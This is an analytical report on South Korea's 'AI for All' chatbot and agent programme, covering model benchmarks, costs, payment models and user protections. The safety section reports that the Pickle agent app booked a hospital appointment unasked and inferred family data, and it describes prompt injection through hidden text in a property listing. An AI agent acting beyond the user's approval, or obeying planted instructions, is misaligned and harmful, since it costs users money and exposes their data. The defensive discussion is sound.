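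Much of Solar Open 2's lead over GPT-5.4 mini comes from Ko-GDPval, a test that Upstage designed itself. It consists of 170 Korean office tasks from 58 occupations, such as preparing a report for a regulator from a set of files. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 on it and GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4. Without Ko-GDPval, the gap between their averages shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.8. Task completion is the right thing to measure, but Upstage trained Solar Open 2 on simulated office work, and its test may resemble those training tasks.

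GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also small, fast models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell much stronger ones. Upstage's comparison shows that a Korean model can beat cheap foreign models at Korean work, but not how it compares with what an expensive ChatGPT or Claude subscription offers.

Upstage's most persuasive evidence about conversation may be a blind comparison with DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Evaluators preferred Solar Open 2 on 44.1 per cent of 835 Korean conversation turns and DeepSeek on 26.6 per cent; the rest were ties. Solar Open 2 did best on honesty, safety and fitting Korean expectations, and the two models were about even on usability. The comparison is better evidence of what users might notice than a two-point lead on an exam, although Upstage ran it.

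### Scores on agent tasks

A.X K2 performed very unevenly on agent tests. It solved 98 per cent of the simulated phone problems in τ²-Bench but only 13 per cent of the banking tasks in τ³-Bench. No model in SK Telecom's comparison reached 23 per cent on the banking tasks, so the low score partly reflects a weakness of the whole field.

The gaps on Terminal Bench and BrowseComp are more specific to A.X K2. SK Telecom says it gave the model only limited reinforcement learning for agent tasks, in which the model attempts a task and is rewarded for doing it well. More of this training could narrow the gaps fairly quickly. SK Telecom can also use Solar Open 2, which Upstage designed around agents, for some requests. That model scored 19.6 per cent on the banking tasks in Upstage's own tests.

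On GDPval, A.X K2 scores 226 Elo points below GLM-5.1, so its work would be expected to win about one in five comparisons between the two. This is a large gap for anyone who wants help with a long report. It probably matters less to someone who wants to find a clinic or request a certificate, because those tasks have fewer steps and a clear result.

BrowseComp is an imperfect guide to web searches in Korea, since a model might do better on Korean sites and subjects. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a web-browsing test based on Korean contexts, should be more relevant to AI for All. A better test than either would use the operators' real connections and count how often people get the right certificate or booking.

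### Have the services reached 90 per cent of paid foreign AI?

Bae told the Cabinet on 1 December that the developers had first aimed to match free foreign services but had now reached over 90 per cent of the performance of paid ones. 김, who reported on the meeting for ZDNet Korea, did not say which test or foreign products were used, or when the comparison was made. The figure could be an average of benchmark scores, ratings by testers or something else, so readers cannot check it from this account.

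The choice of measure could change the result completely. A.X K2's score is 94 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's on GPQA Diamond, 77 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and 55 per cent on Terminal Bench. On BrowseComp, its score is 32 per cent of GLM-5.1's. On two of the Korean tests, A.X K2 beats the best foreign score. All of these comparisons are with open-weight models, and the strongest paid models would generally be harder to match.

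Even if a Korean model does achieve 90 per cent of a foreign model's performance, users could notice the difference. If a foreign service answers 98 per cent of everyday questions correctly, a Korean service at 90 per cent of that level would answer about 88 per cent correctly. It would make about six times as many mistakes, 12 in every hundred answers instead of two. On a very hard test where the foreign model scores 30 per cent, the same ratio would mean a difference of only three points.

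The benchmarks test models, but Bae's claim was about services, which may do better than their main model alone because they can add search, official data and some use of foreign models. His claim is therefore plausible for everyday Korean questions, but much less so for programming, research or long agent tasks. A week earlier, he had said more modestly that the services could compete with American ones "to some degree".

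To make the claim useful, the ministry would need to name the foreign products and let independent testers give each service the same Korean questions and tasks. It should publish separate results for chatbots and agents, because an average could hide poor results on agent tasks.

### KT's token factory

KT is building a "token factory" to connect several Korean models and use a suitable one for each task. 김 reported on 14 October that the company aims to improve token efficiency by at least 20 per cent.

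He did not describe how the system chooses a model. Such systems, often called routers, generally use a small program, which may itself be a language model, to estimate the subject and difficulty of each request. For example, the program sends a question about an office's opening hours to a cheap model and a comparison of two rental contracts to a more capable one. Some routers also check the answer and try a stronger model if it seems poor.

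Routing can save a lot of computation because most people don't need the best model for most questions. But the router can misclassify a hard question as easy. A short question about whether a person qualifies for a benefit may depend on several exceptions, and a small model may give a confident but wrong answer. Switching models mid-conversation also takes extra computation, because the new model has to process the earlier messages before it can reply.

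The 20 per cent target is hard to interpret without a definition and a starting point. KT could mean 20 per cent more work from each token, which would require about 17 per cent fewer tokens for the same work, or it could mean 20 per cent fewer tokens. Neither figure shows how much money KT would save, because a token costs more to produce with a large model than with a small one. KT could even save money while using more tokens, by moving requests to cheaper models.

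Korean models have an advantage here. A model's tokenizer divides text into tokens, and one designed for Korean can fit more Korean text into each token. Upstage found that foreign models' tokenizers need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as Solar Open 2's for the same Korean text. The saving grows during agent tasks because the model has to keep a long record of earlier steps. If Solar Pro 4 has a similar tokenizer, KT could meet part of its target just by sending suitable requests to that model.

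### Can local connections make up for a weaker model?

Lee Hong-cheol, who runs KT's agent business, told the October seminar that foreign AI services were very good but had clear limits in carrying out everyday tasks. His argument is strong for simple tasks. Issuing a certificate requires a connection to Government24, and a moderately good model can do it once connected. Similarly, KT's plan for comparing air conditioners on Danawa depends more on access to current prices than on advanced reasoning.

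Access to more data doesn't always improve a model's answers, because the model has to judge whether the information is correct. SK Telecom tested this with questions about Korean manufacturing, some of which had no valid answer. A.X K2 scored 69.0 under normal conditions but 41.4 when it also received a document containing a false answer. It still had the best result of the six models tested. An agent that reads partners' pages and official notices will sometimes find outdated or incorrect information.

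The operators will also be at a disadvantage at launch because they will not yet have added many of the connections that could set their services apart. So in December, people will be able to compare the services with ChatGPT on tasks where foreign models are strongest and local connections help least.

How many people notice the gap between Korean and foreign models will depend on what they ask. Someone who wants a polite message to a landlord or an explanation of a tax term may find a Korean model as good or better. People who already pay for foreign AI to write software or analyse long documents are likely to notice the gap within a day. The operators could use foreign models for some of the hardest requests, up to the programme's 20 per cent limit.

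## Who pays, and will the services stay free?

AI for All is due to open free of charge, but the government has not decided whether it will stay free. For now, taxpayers pay for the processors that the government lends the operators, and they are due to contribute to operating costs in 2027. The operators have to cover the rest, though they may earn money from advertising and paid features.

### Public support in 2026 and 2027

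This year the government is lending the three operators 512 Nvidia B200 processors in total. *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* (Han and Shin, 2026) gives 512 as the number for the whole programme. An August article by the Electronic Times reporter 박 can be read as promising 512 to each consortium, but it also describes the shares as unequal.

If the ministry kept to its July plan of giving the top bidder twice as many processors as each of the others, one operator has 256 and the other two have 128 each. The ministry kept the ranking secret, so outsiders do not know which operator has the larger share. Some consortia also planned to use their own processors.

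The ministry proposed 250 billion won (roughly $175 million at 2025 exchange rates) for 2027. Han and Shin reported how the ministry would divide the money.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing about 2,000 B200s | about 170 billion won | 68% |
| Operating money, 10 billion won per consortium | 30 billion won | 12% |
| Shared fund for adding outside developers' agents to the three services | 50 billion won | 20% |

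The lease comes to about 85 million won per processor, or 9,700 won an hour if the processor runs all year. The operating money is for developing systems and working with partner companies. If SK Telecom split its 10 billion won evenly with its 19 partners, each company would get 500 million won, enough for only a handful of engineers.

The division of processors is likely to change in March. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy bureau, said in September that the ministry would probably give more to operators whose services had more active users.

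This is sensible because it keeps processors from sitting idle. But an operator that starts with 128 processors may answer slowly at busy times, lose users as a result, and then lose processors too. The rule could also reward waste if the ministry measured activity in tokens, because an operator could raise its count by giving longer answers. Counting completed requests would be safer.

AI for All's 250 billion won is less than 3 per cent of the 9.42 trillion won the ministry proposed for AI in 2027, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The ministry wanted to spend 15 times as much, 3.85 trillion won, on 10,000 next-generation Nvidia processors, mainly to develop a model that can compete with the world's best.

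The government almost certainly also counts the AI for All money as part of its "citizen participation budget", which since 2018 has funded projects that members of the public propose or help to choose. *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억* (손, 2026) reports that the 2027 proposal raised this budget from 13.7 billion won this year to 301 billion won, of which 250 billion was for helping the whole population use AI. That amount and purpose match AI for All. The programme began as a presidential pledge, so the record size of the participation budget is little indication of how much more influence citizens have over spending.

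### What the National Assembly approved

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. It cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and added 10.3 trillion, bringing the total to 825 trillion won, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026).

The science ministry will get 29.73 trillion won, including 9.4 trillion for AI. The total is 81.5 billion won more than it asked for. The ministry's summary lists AI for All among the projects it will speed up but gives no separate amount for it, according to *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026).

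The 250 billion won therefore probably survived, but the published totals do not prove it. The AI budget is rounded to the nearest 100 billion won, so a cut of up to about 70 billion to AI for All would not show. A cut of the full 250 billion would be visible in the totals unless the Assembly had added a similar sum elsewhere in the AI budget.

### How many people can the processors serve?

A rough calculation shows what the processors can do. The figures for use are an illustration, since the services have no public users yet.

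Suppose the three services have 10 million monthly active users between them, the programme's minimum target, and a fifth of them use a service on any given day. If each of those 2 million people gets ten answers of 1,000 tokens, the models would have to generate 20 billion tokens a day, or about 231,000 a second on average. Demand varies over the day, so suppose the peak is three times the average, or about 694,000 tokens a second. Each processor would then have to generate about 1,360 tokens a second if there were 512 of them, or about 347 if there were 2,000.

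For comparison, Nvidia announced in March 2025 that a server with eight B200s could generate more than 30,000 tokens a second using DeepSeek-R1, or about 3,750 per processor. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, so it is close in size to A.X K2 and K-EXAONE 2.0. Nvidia's figure comes from a test designed to produce as much text as possible. A live service has to answer quickly and keep some processors in reserve, so it will get less from each one. Better software and smaller models raise the output per processor.

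On these assumptions, this year's 512 processors are enough for an ordinary chatbot, with some capacity to spare. They are divided unequally, so some operators have less spare capacity than others. Han and Shin reported that each consortium aims for 5 million monthly users by December. If each reached that number and its users behaved as in the example, an operator with 128 processors would need about 2,710 tokens a second from each processor at the busiest time, nearly three-quarters of Nvidia's maximum. SK Telecom may face the most pressure, because its assistant already has more than 10 million monthly users.

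Agent tasks need much more computing than simple answers. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to make a booking and writes 500 tokens at each step. It writes 5,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for a simple answer. If its instructions and list of tools take up 3,000 tokens and each step adds another 1,000, the model also reads 3,000 tokens before the first step and 12,000 before the last, or 75,000 over the ten steps. Reading a token takes less processor time than writing one, and software can store most of the results of reading earlier text so that the model doesn't repeat the work. But the stored results fill memory that the processor could otherwise use to serve other people.

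The table shows what happens if two of each person's ten daily requests become agent tasks of this kind. It counts only the tokens the model writes, so it understates the cost of agents.

| Daily use (illustration) | Tokens written a day | Per processor each second at the peak, with 512 | Per processor each second at the peak, with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million people, ten answers each | 20 billion | 1,360 | 347 |
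| 2 million people, eight answers and two agent tasks each | 36 billion | 2,440 | 625 |
| 10 million people, ten answers each | 100 billion | 6,780 | 1,740 |
| 10 million people, eight answers and two agent tasks each | 180 billion | 12,200 | 3,125 |

Gong Jin-ho, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, told reporters in September that about 2,000 B200s could serve around 10 million users a day and that the budget was sufficient, as 서 reported. That is plausible for short chatbot answers, because the rows for 10 million people show each processor running at a little under half of Nvidia's maximum. With two agent tasks per person, each would have to run at more than 80 per cent of that maximum, not counting any of the reading.

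If people used a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before replying, and each answer took 5,000 tokens, 10 million daily users would need about 8,700 tokens a second from each of the 2,000 processors, more than twice the maximum. The claim therefore holds only if most people ask fairly simple questions and the operators send those to a fast mode or a small model.

An operator can promise "no cap on use", but with a fixed number of processors it will have to make people wait, give shorter answers or switch to a weaker model at busy times. Heavy users would probably notice a queue, but a switch to a weaker model would be harder to spot, so the operators should tell users when it happens.

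Cheaper processors would reduce the programme's costs. Baek Jun-ho, chief executive of the chip company FuriosaAI, said at the September briefing that the company would try to have Korean chips produce 70 to 80 per cent of AI for All's tokens at an economical cost. Han and Shin gave no date for this goal. FuriosaAI belongs to Kakao's consortium and would sell some of those chips. The 2027 budget is based on Nvidia processors.

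### The Cabinet meeting of 1 December

The argument about price began when Bae Kyung-hoon told the Cabinet that AI for All's first competitive advantage was offering people a free service close to the paid version of foreign AI. He had presented this plan in July, and President Lee Jae-myung had promised a free chatbot during his campaign.

Lee now said that free provision was "not very desirable" and told Bae to find a way to charge that would not be a burden. According to 최, Lee argued that people place little value on a free service, so they should pay to show that it has value, even if they get the money back. He also argued that companies that keep receiving a fixed amount to run a service have no reason to work hard. He added that the programme must not fail.

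He then made several suggestions:

- The government could give people coupons to spend on AI, so that a company would earn more when more people chose it.
- People could pay a fee and get the money back. 최 expected the government to discuss refunds in local currency, a kind of money that people can spend only at businesses in their own area, and the refund might be worth more than the fee.
- People who use Korean AI could receive a "data dividend", since their use produces data that improves it. Frequent users would get more.
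- People who study with AI for All could earn points and convert them into local currency.

The data dividend was also a way to attract users. 최 reported that Lee thought the country needed its own model for national security, but that the model would win users only if it performed well and offered benefits. According to 김 in ZDNet Korea, Lee told the Cabinet that people used to foreign AI would need an extra reason to choose a Korean service.

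Bae defended free use but accepted part of the idea. He said the government might give people "mileage", similar to airline points, for sharing data about how they used the services. In his reply, he did not address the president's complaint that companies need a reason to compete.

As of 6 December, the government has announced no decision. Edaily reported that on the evening of the meeting it was still considering vouchers and a data dividend, and Bae repeated the promise of free use the next day. Charging from 15 December would require prices, a payment system and terms of use within days, so the launch will almost certainly be free, and the disagreement is about 2027.

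Money will still be an obstacle. The Assembly passed the 2027 budget the day after Lee spoke, before ministries could have designed and costed a coupon. The government could divert some of the 250 billion won, but most of that is for processors, which the services will need however people pay for them. A coupon of any size would probably require extra money during the year.

### Are the president's objections right?

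Lee's first reason is weak for this kind of product. Koreans already use KakaoTalk, search engines and foreign chatbots for free, and do not seem to think them worthless. Only about 9 per cent of Korean generative AI users pay for a subscription. People judge a chatbot mainly by its answers, which they can test in a minute. Bad answers would give a free service a poor reputation, and charging a fee would not improve them.

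The second reason is better, although the plan for 2027 already deals with some of it. Only the 30 billion won of operating money, 12 per cent of the budget, is a fixed payment of the kind Lee described. From March, processors are supposed to be allocated according to use, and a service with few users may lose its place in the programme. But extra processors are a strange reward, because they let a successful operator serve more people without giving it any profit. Those users also add costs, such as customer support, so a company could reasonably prefer to stay small.

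The view that public money should reward the companies people choose has support outside the government. Ko Byung-chul, a professor of computer engineering at Keimyung University, warned that the state could take business from private companies if it developed AI services or chatbots for citizens itself. He wanted public bodies to buy commercial Korean services instead, so that start-ups could build the sales record they need to win other customers, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. AI for All falls between these two approaches. Companies own the services, but the state supplies their processors and requires the services to be free. This hurts Korean companies outside the programme that sell chatbots. A coupon that people could spend with any Korean provider would be closer to what Ko wants.

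### Free service, coupon, refund or data reward

The government has not worked out any of the alternatives in detail. The table compares them as Lee and Bae described them, and most of the entries are inferences from how such schemes usually work.

| | Public cost | Access | Competition | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free service | About 250 billion won proposed for 2027 | Easiest, with nothing to claim or pay | Operators compete for users, but not on price | No payment records needed |
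| Coupon | Depends on its value and how many people spend it | Good if it arrives automatically | Strong if income follows users' choices | Records of who chose which service |
| Refundable fee | The refunds, plus the cost of handling payments twice | Worst for people without a bank card or spare money | Similar to a coupon | Payment and refund records linked to a person |
| Data reward | The rewards, plus checks against cheating | Open to all, but pays frequent users most | Operators may compete to collect more data | Pays people to reveal more |

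If the chatbot and the public-service agent stay free without a cap, people could spend coupons only on specialised features, so the coupons would not make operators compete over the basic service. But charging for the basic service would shut out people who never collect or use their coupon, probably including many of those the programme most wants to reach.

Generous coupons would also be expensive. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs between 20,000 and 30,000 won a month in South Korea, according to the news site Wikitree's *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스* (2026). Giving 10 million people a coupon for 20,000 won a month would cost 2.4 trillion won a year, nearly ten times the proposed budget of 250 billion won. Dividing that budget among 10 million users would give each about 2,100 won a month. Dividing it among all 52 million residents would give each about 400 won a month, which would hardly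 justify issuing coupons.

Where people could spend coupons would matter as much as how much the coupons were worth. If only the three operators could accept them, coupons would move public money between companies that already receive it. Letting Naver, Genon and other Korean companies accept them would widen the market and make it easier to replace a poor operator. Kakao might still collect a large share of the coupons without being the best, because its service already reaches almost everyone.

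The refundable fee is the least attractive design. Suppose 10 million people pay 5,000 won a month and the government returns all of it in local currency. The operators would receive 600 billion won a year in fees, and the state would spend the same amount on refunds. In effect the state would be paying the operators, but people would have to pay first and then claim the money back. Some would forget or be unable to claim, so people who find paperwork difficult would end up paying the most.

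Local currency would bring some trade to small shops, but the government can support them without a chatbot programme. If the refund were worth more than the fee, as 최 suggested it might be, some people would subscribe for the money and never use the AI. The operators would have more subscribers, but the ministry would learn less about whether their services were any good.

A data reward is different because it can be added to a free service. It also has the best principle behind it, which is that people have some claim to a share of the value their use of AI adds to a company's model. But it is hard to decide what to pay for. Paying by volume would encourage people to have pointless conversations or automate them, and that data could make a model worse. Paying for useful data means judging each contribution, and the operator would have to explain why one person's medical question was worth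 more than another's.

Paying 10 million people a reward of 1,000 won a month would cost the state 120 billion won a year, almost half the proposed budget, yet it would give each person little reason to leave ChatGPT. The reward would matter most to people who are short of money, so they would have the strongest reason to share conversations about their health or debts. Their consent would then be less free than it looked. Payment would therefore make good rules on personal data (see the next section) more necessary.

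Bae's July essay suggested letting people spend their mileage only on AI. That would make it cheaper, because an operator could supply the extra use from processors that were idle at night. But mileage has the same problem as the coupon, because people don't need points for a service that is already free and unlimited. The points would have to buy paid features, and they would be worth less if the free service were more generous.

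Lee's proposal to reward study is closest to the programme's aim of teaching people to use AI. It could pay a beginner as much as an expert, whereas a data dividend based on how often people use AI would mostly reward those already comfortable with it. But it is easier for an operator to record that someone opened a lesson than to measure whether they learned anything. A short practical test, such as checking an AI answer that contains an error, would be better evidence of learning than hours of use.

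The government could get most of the benefit of coupons without issuing any. It could keep the services free and replace the fixed 10 billion won with a payment for each task a service completes correctly, with random checks on quality. Operators would have a reason to work hard, and people would not have to claim anything. These payments would not show people that the service has a price, as Lee wants, but an annual statement of what their use cost could do so more cheaply than a refund.

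### Paid extras, advertising and commissions

Even if the president drops his objection, some features will probably cost money. Many of the agents that would set the services apart are specialised, in areas such as finance, health and tax, so operators may charge for them. A person may get free answers about a hospital but have to pay extra for a more capable medical agent. 최 and 윤's late November comparison of the three services gave no prices for paid features.

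Judging by their partners, the operators could make money in other ways. KT could charge its shopping and property partners, such as Danawa and Zigbang, a commission when the AI brings them a customer. Kakao wants people to shop, book and pay inside KakaoTalk, and it could also take a share of what outside developers earn in its agent marketplace. SK Telecom could charge for advanced features or include them in its more expensive phone plans. A good assistant might also keep customers from switching to another phone company, which could make A.dot All worth running at a loss.

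Shopping is attractive because a commission could far exceed the cost of an answer. If the 170 billion won lease served the 2 million daily users in the first example, each answer would cost about 23 won in processor time. A 2 per cent commission on a 400,000 won air conditioner would bring in 8,000 won, enough to pay for more than 300 answers, while an answer about a housing benefit would bring in nothing.

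Commissions also give an operator a reason to recommend whatever earns it the most. Search engines have the same conflict of interest, but they usually show several results, with the advertisements marked. An agent may suggest only one option and then offer to buy it. The operators should say when a partner pays them for a recommendation. The ministry should keep all advertising out of the public-service agent, so that someone who asks about help with debts doesn't get an advertisement for a loan.

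### What happens when public support ends?

One of the programme's unsolved problems, according to 최 and 윤, is finding a business model that could keep the services free after government support ends. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wants the state to withdraw once a market exists, but AI for All has no announced end date. Budgets run for one year at a time, so the operators cannot be sure of support in 2028.

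Subscriptions alone are unlikely to replace government support. Suppose the services have 10 million monthly users and 9 per cent of them pay, the same share as among generative AI users today. Each of those 900,000 subscribers would have to pay about 15,700 won a month to cover a lease of 170 billion won. Replacing the full 250 billion won would take about 23,000 won a month, around the price of ChatGPT Plus. These figures exclude the operators' own spending. The share who pay would probably be below 9 per cent, because the Korean services would also have an unlimited free version.

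Advertising and commissions would have to earn 17,000 won a year from each monthly user to cover the same lease. That seems more achievable, particularly if computing gets cheaper, but it would suit some operators better than others. KT and Kakao have shops and payment services to build on. SK Telecom's phone line for older people has less room for advertising because callers can't skip an advertisement as easily as readers can.

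An operator whose income fell short could limit free use, move more features behind a subscription, use smaller models or close the service. Closure is a real possibility, as Kakao closed its Kanana app in October. Losing the general chatbot would matter less, because people could go back to the free versions of foreign chatbots. People who depended on an agent to find benefits and file applications would have no obvious substitute, unless the interior ministry's own assistant was ready by then.

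The government would do better to plan separately for the Korean chatbot and the public-service agent. It could leave the chatbot to succeed or fail in the market, and pay for the agent permanently, as it pays for Government24. The agent is less likely to support itself, because its users have little money to spend and advertisers should not be targeting them. Its running costs should also be modest, since most people apply for benefits only a few times a year.

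## What protects users when an agent acts for them?

On 15 December, users' best protection will be that the services do rather little on their behalf. The riskier agents are mostly due in 2027, which gives the government some time to write rules it lacked when it designed the programme. Park Yun-gyu, the head of NIPA, admitted on 26 November that the first plans had not given much weight to problems with agents (이, 2026, *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화*).

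Those problems have since been reported with Pickle, a private agent app that began a beta in South Korea on 14 October. According to 이, the app reportedly phoned a hospital to book an appointment without being asked, and worked out personal information about users' families from linked data.

### Four risks

The most familiar risk is exposure of personal data. SK Telecom wants to offer medical information based on a user's health records, so a leak could reveal an illness the user has kept from an employer. Agents increase this risk by passing details to clinics, shops and other companies. They can also infer things users never told them, such as details about a user's family from searches for a children's doctor near one address and a care home near another.

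An outsider may be able to get an agent to give data away. *AI에이전트 시대, 프라이버시보호는?...개보위, 2차 민관 회의* (방, 2026) reported that "prompt injection" was among the threats named in interviews with 15 companies for the privacy regulator. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a property listing could contain invisible text telling the agent to send the user's phone number to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the listing as one stream of text, and may not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the hidden ones.

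A wrong answer can harm users even if their data stays private. Suppose a freelancer asks about tax and the chatbot wrongly lists an expense as deductible. The freelancer claims it, and two years later the tax office demands the unpaid tax and a penalty. Asking the freelancer to confirm the deduction would not have helped, because they had no way of knowing it was wrong.

An agent may also do something the user did not approve. A user might ask SK Telecom's phone agent to "see if the clinic can fit me in on Thursday", wanting it only to ask, and the agent might book the appointment. A phone call could correct this misunderstanding, but the same mistake with a non-refundable ticket would cost the user money.

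Finally, someone may pose as the user. A violent former partner with the user's phone and passcode could ask SK Telecom's planned certificate service for a resident registration transcript and learn the user's new address. A confirmation message would not prevent this, because the impostor would receive it and approve the request.

An impostor could also pose as the agent. SK Telecom wants its AI to phone users' relatives with messages, so people may get used to an artificial voice speaking for a son or daughter. Phone scammers could imitate these calls. The company should never let the agent ask a relative for money or a password, and should tell the public about this rule.

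### The announced safeguards

NIPA and the three operators are discussing privacy, security and guardrails, which are limits built into a system to stop harmful behaviour. Moon Jang-won, who heads NIPA's AI utilisation division, told reporters that the companies were sharing information about all three. NIPA is considering the risks at the design stage because many outside agents may later connect to the services. It plans to admit the developers of those agents only once privacy and security measures are in place.

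These talks are a sensible start, but they have not yet produced rules. The ministry had outlined privacy and security measures at the September briefing, according to Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services*. Nearly three months later, Park still said he expected the operators to come up with stronger ones.

The programme also has a red team, a group of testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. 김 reported on 1 December that the team was working during the beta, but did not say who its members were or what they had found. The ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency published a guide to red-team testing in July, along with a manual on AI security threats (방, 2026, *"AI 보안위협 이렇게 대응하세요"...과기정통부, 매뉴얼 발간*). A red team is well suited to finding leaks and ways to impersonate a user, but it is less likely to notice that a chatbot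 gives the wrong income limit for one of several hundred benefits. People who know the benefits should check for errors of that kind.

The ministry was still forming a response team in early December. The team's announced task is to gather the public's opinions, which falls short of handling complaints. A user whose agent booked the wrong train needs someone who can cancel the ticket or order a refund. Kim Myung-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, made a similar point in November, saying that a state that has decided to become an AI society must give people somewhere to take the new problems it brings them (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*).

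Kakao's planned checks on outside agents address a narrower problem, since they cover only agents in its own marketplace.

The delay to 2027 is probably the strongest safeguard, because it postpones mistakes such as booking the wrong KTX ticket. But it doesn't protect people from wrong answers, since they will be able to ask the chatbots about tax, medicines and benefits from the first day. SK Telecom also plans to release some agents in December.

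### When should an agent stop and ask?

Companies that already use agents have a partial safeguard against unapproved actions. Over about six weeks from July, Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the university KAIST, surveyed 15 Korean and foreign organisations that develop or use AI. They generally required a person to give final approval for payments, changes to personal data, transfers of data outside the organisation and changes to permissions, according to 최 (2026), in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야"*. The second request for consent that SK Telecom was considering in September would follow the same practice.

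Some organisations also moved control over access from the model to a separate permission system, which determines whether the agent may open personal data or send it elsewhere. This is a good defence against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour still cannot change the permissions. For example, an agent looking for flats could send the user's phone number only to the estate agent the user had chosen.

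Approval works less well if the agent asks for it too often, because people stop reading and press "yes". The operators should save it for steps that are costly or hard to reverse, and put the important facts in the question. "Book the 7:30 train on Friday for 59,800 won, with no refund?" is much better than "Proceed?" On A.dot All's phone line, the agent would have to read the question aloud and check that it heard the answer correctly.

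### What privacy law requires

The Personal Information Protection Act applies to the operators as it does to other companies. They need consent or another legal ground to collect personal data, and may collect only as much as the purpose requires. An agent that books a restaurant can therefore justify using a name and phone number, but not reading the user's whole address book. Operators must also keep the data secure, and they generally need separate consent for health information.

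The Act also requires companies to delete data they no longer need. The AI agent Pickle keeps records of how it used people's cards and linked accounts for 365 days, even if the user closes the account, according to its technical documents. Pickle's staff cannot delete them sooner. An official at the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, said this could be a problem if the records were no longer needed for their original purpose or the user had asked for deletion, according to 서 (2026), in *AI 에이전트 '피클', 탈퇴해도 개인정보 1년간 보관⋯개보위 "법 위반 소지 있어*.

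Yet a user who disputes a payment needs this kind of record. If the company has deleted it, nobody can show whether the user approved the purchase. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a short record of each action, its time and the user's approval for a fixed period, and delete the conversation much earlier.

The regulator plans to publish guidance on agents and personal data by the end of the year, so it may appear after the services open. The guidance needs to settle questions raised in Kim's survey, in which eight of the 15 organisations were unsure about the legal status and responsibility of the companies involved, and seven about how much of a user's authority an AI can take on. Six mentioned how long to keep conversations and long-term memory, which matters for EeumCube's planned memory. Kim wanted the guidance to list what an agent may do without approval and to divide responsibility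 between the model developer, the service company and the providers of outside tools.

### Can the operators train AI on conversations?

Users' protection will depend on each operator's terms and on what users agree to. Neither 이's report on the safety talks nor 김's on the Cabinet meeting of 1 December describes those terms. At that meeting, Bae Kyung-hoon spoke of rewarding people who share data about their activity, which suggests that he sees sharing as voluntary. People should still check the settings before they discuss their health or debts, because the programme's supporters want to improve Korean models with usage data.

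Current law gives an operator two main ways to train on users' conversations. It can ask for consent, or it can replace names and other identifying details and use the data without consent for scientific research, which can include developing technology. Conversations are hard to disguise, however, because a person who describes a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may be recognisable without a name.

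A third route opens on 9 March 2027, when an amendment to the Act creates an exception that lets companies use personal data to develop AI. In July the regulator said this would allow them to use original data for AI that serves the public interest if they take safety measures suited to the case (방, 2026, *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축*). The regulator's draft rules of 23 November would require companies to appoint a person in charge and destroy the data once they no longer need it. The draft also sets out how the regulator would examine and decide on cases (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*).

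An AI for All operator would have a fairly good argument that its model serves the public interest, since the government chose it to serve the whole population. The regulator should ask the operator why it could not get consent from people who use its service every day.

Who can see a conversation depends partly on how the operator runs its models. Some of the operator's own staff will probably have access, if only to investigate faults. If SK Telecom runs another company's open-weight model on its own or borrowed processors, that company need not see the conversation. If an operator sends the request to another company through an API, that company receives the text. Partners and outside agents receive whatever the task requires, and a government office receives any application made to it. Paying for the processors does not in itself entitle the science ministry to read what people write.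 Operators could explain most of this in a one-page list of who receives what.

### What the AI Basic Act adds

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to label what the AI produces. Companies that fail to give notice can be fined up to 30 million won (about $21,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

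The duty is to notify users, so it probably does not cover a restaurant owner who answers a call from SK Telecom's agent. The company plans to have the agent identify itself anyway. A legal duty would be better, because other companies might not have their agents do this if they decide that restaurants hang up less often on a voice that seems human.

The Act sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes uses such as healthcare, loan assessments and public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service. Providers must manage risks, explain results as far as they can and have a person supervise the system. These duties probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that explains a housing benefit, but they probably would if a ministry used the same model to accept or reject applications. The distinction makes sense for government decisions, but an eligible family that never applies because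 of a chatbot's mistake loses as much as one that an official wrongly rejects.

The law also has no definition of an agent. Eom Yeol, who heads AI policy at the science ministry, said on 25 November that one was needed and that the ministry was considering amending the Act (이, 2026, *'피클'이 촉발한 AI 비서 규율 논의…정부, 법 개정 만지작*). Bae admitted the same day that neither the government nor companies had discussed policy on agents much.

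Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 이 that no existing law deals well with agents and that amending the AI Basic Act would not be enough. This seems right, because one phone call by an agent can involve contract law, privacy law and a telecom company's identity checks. Even with a good legal definition of an agent, those rules would still have to change.

### Why companies blocked Pickle

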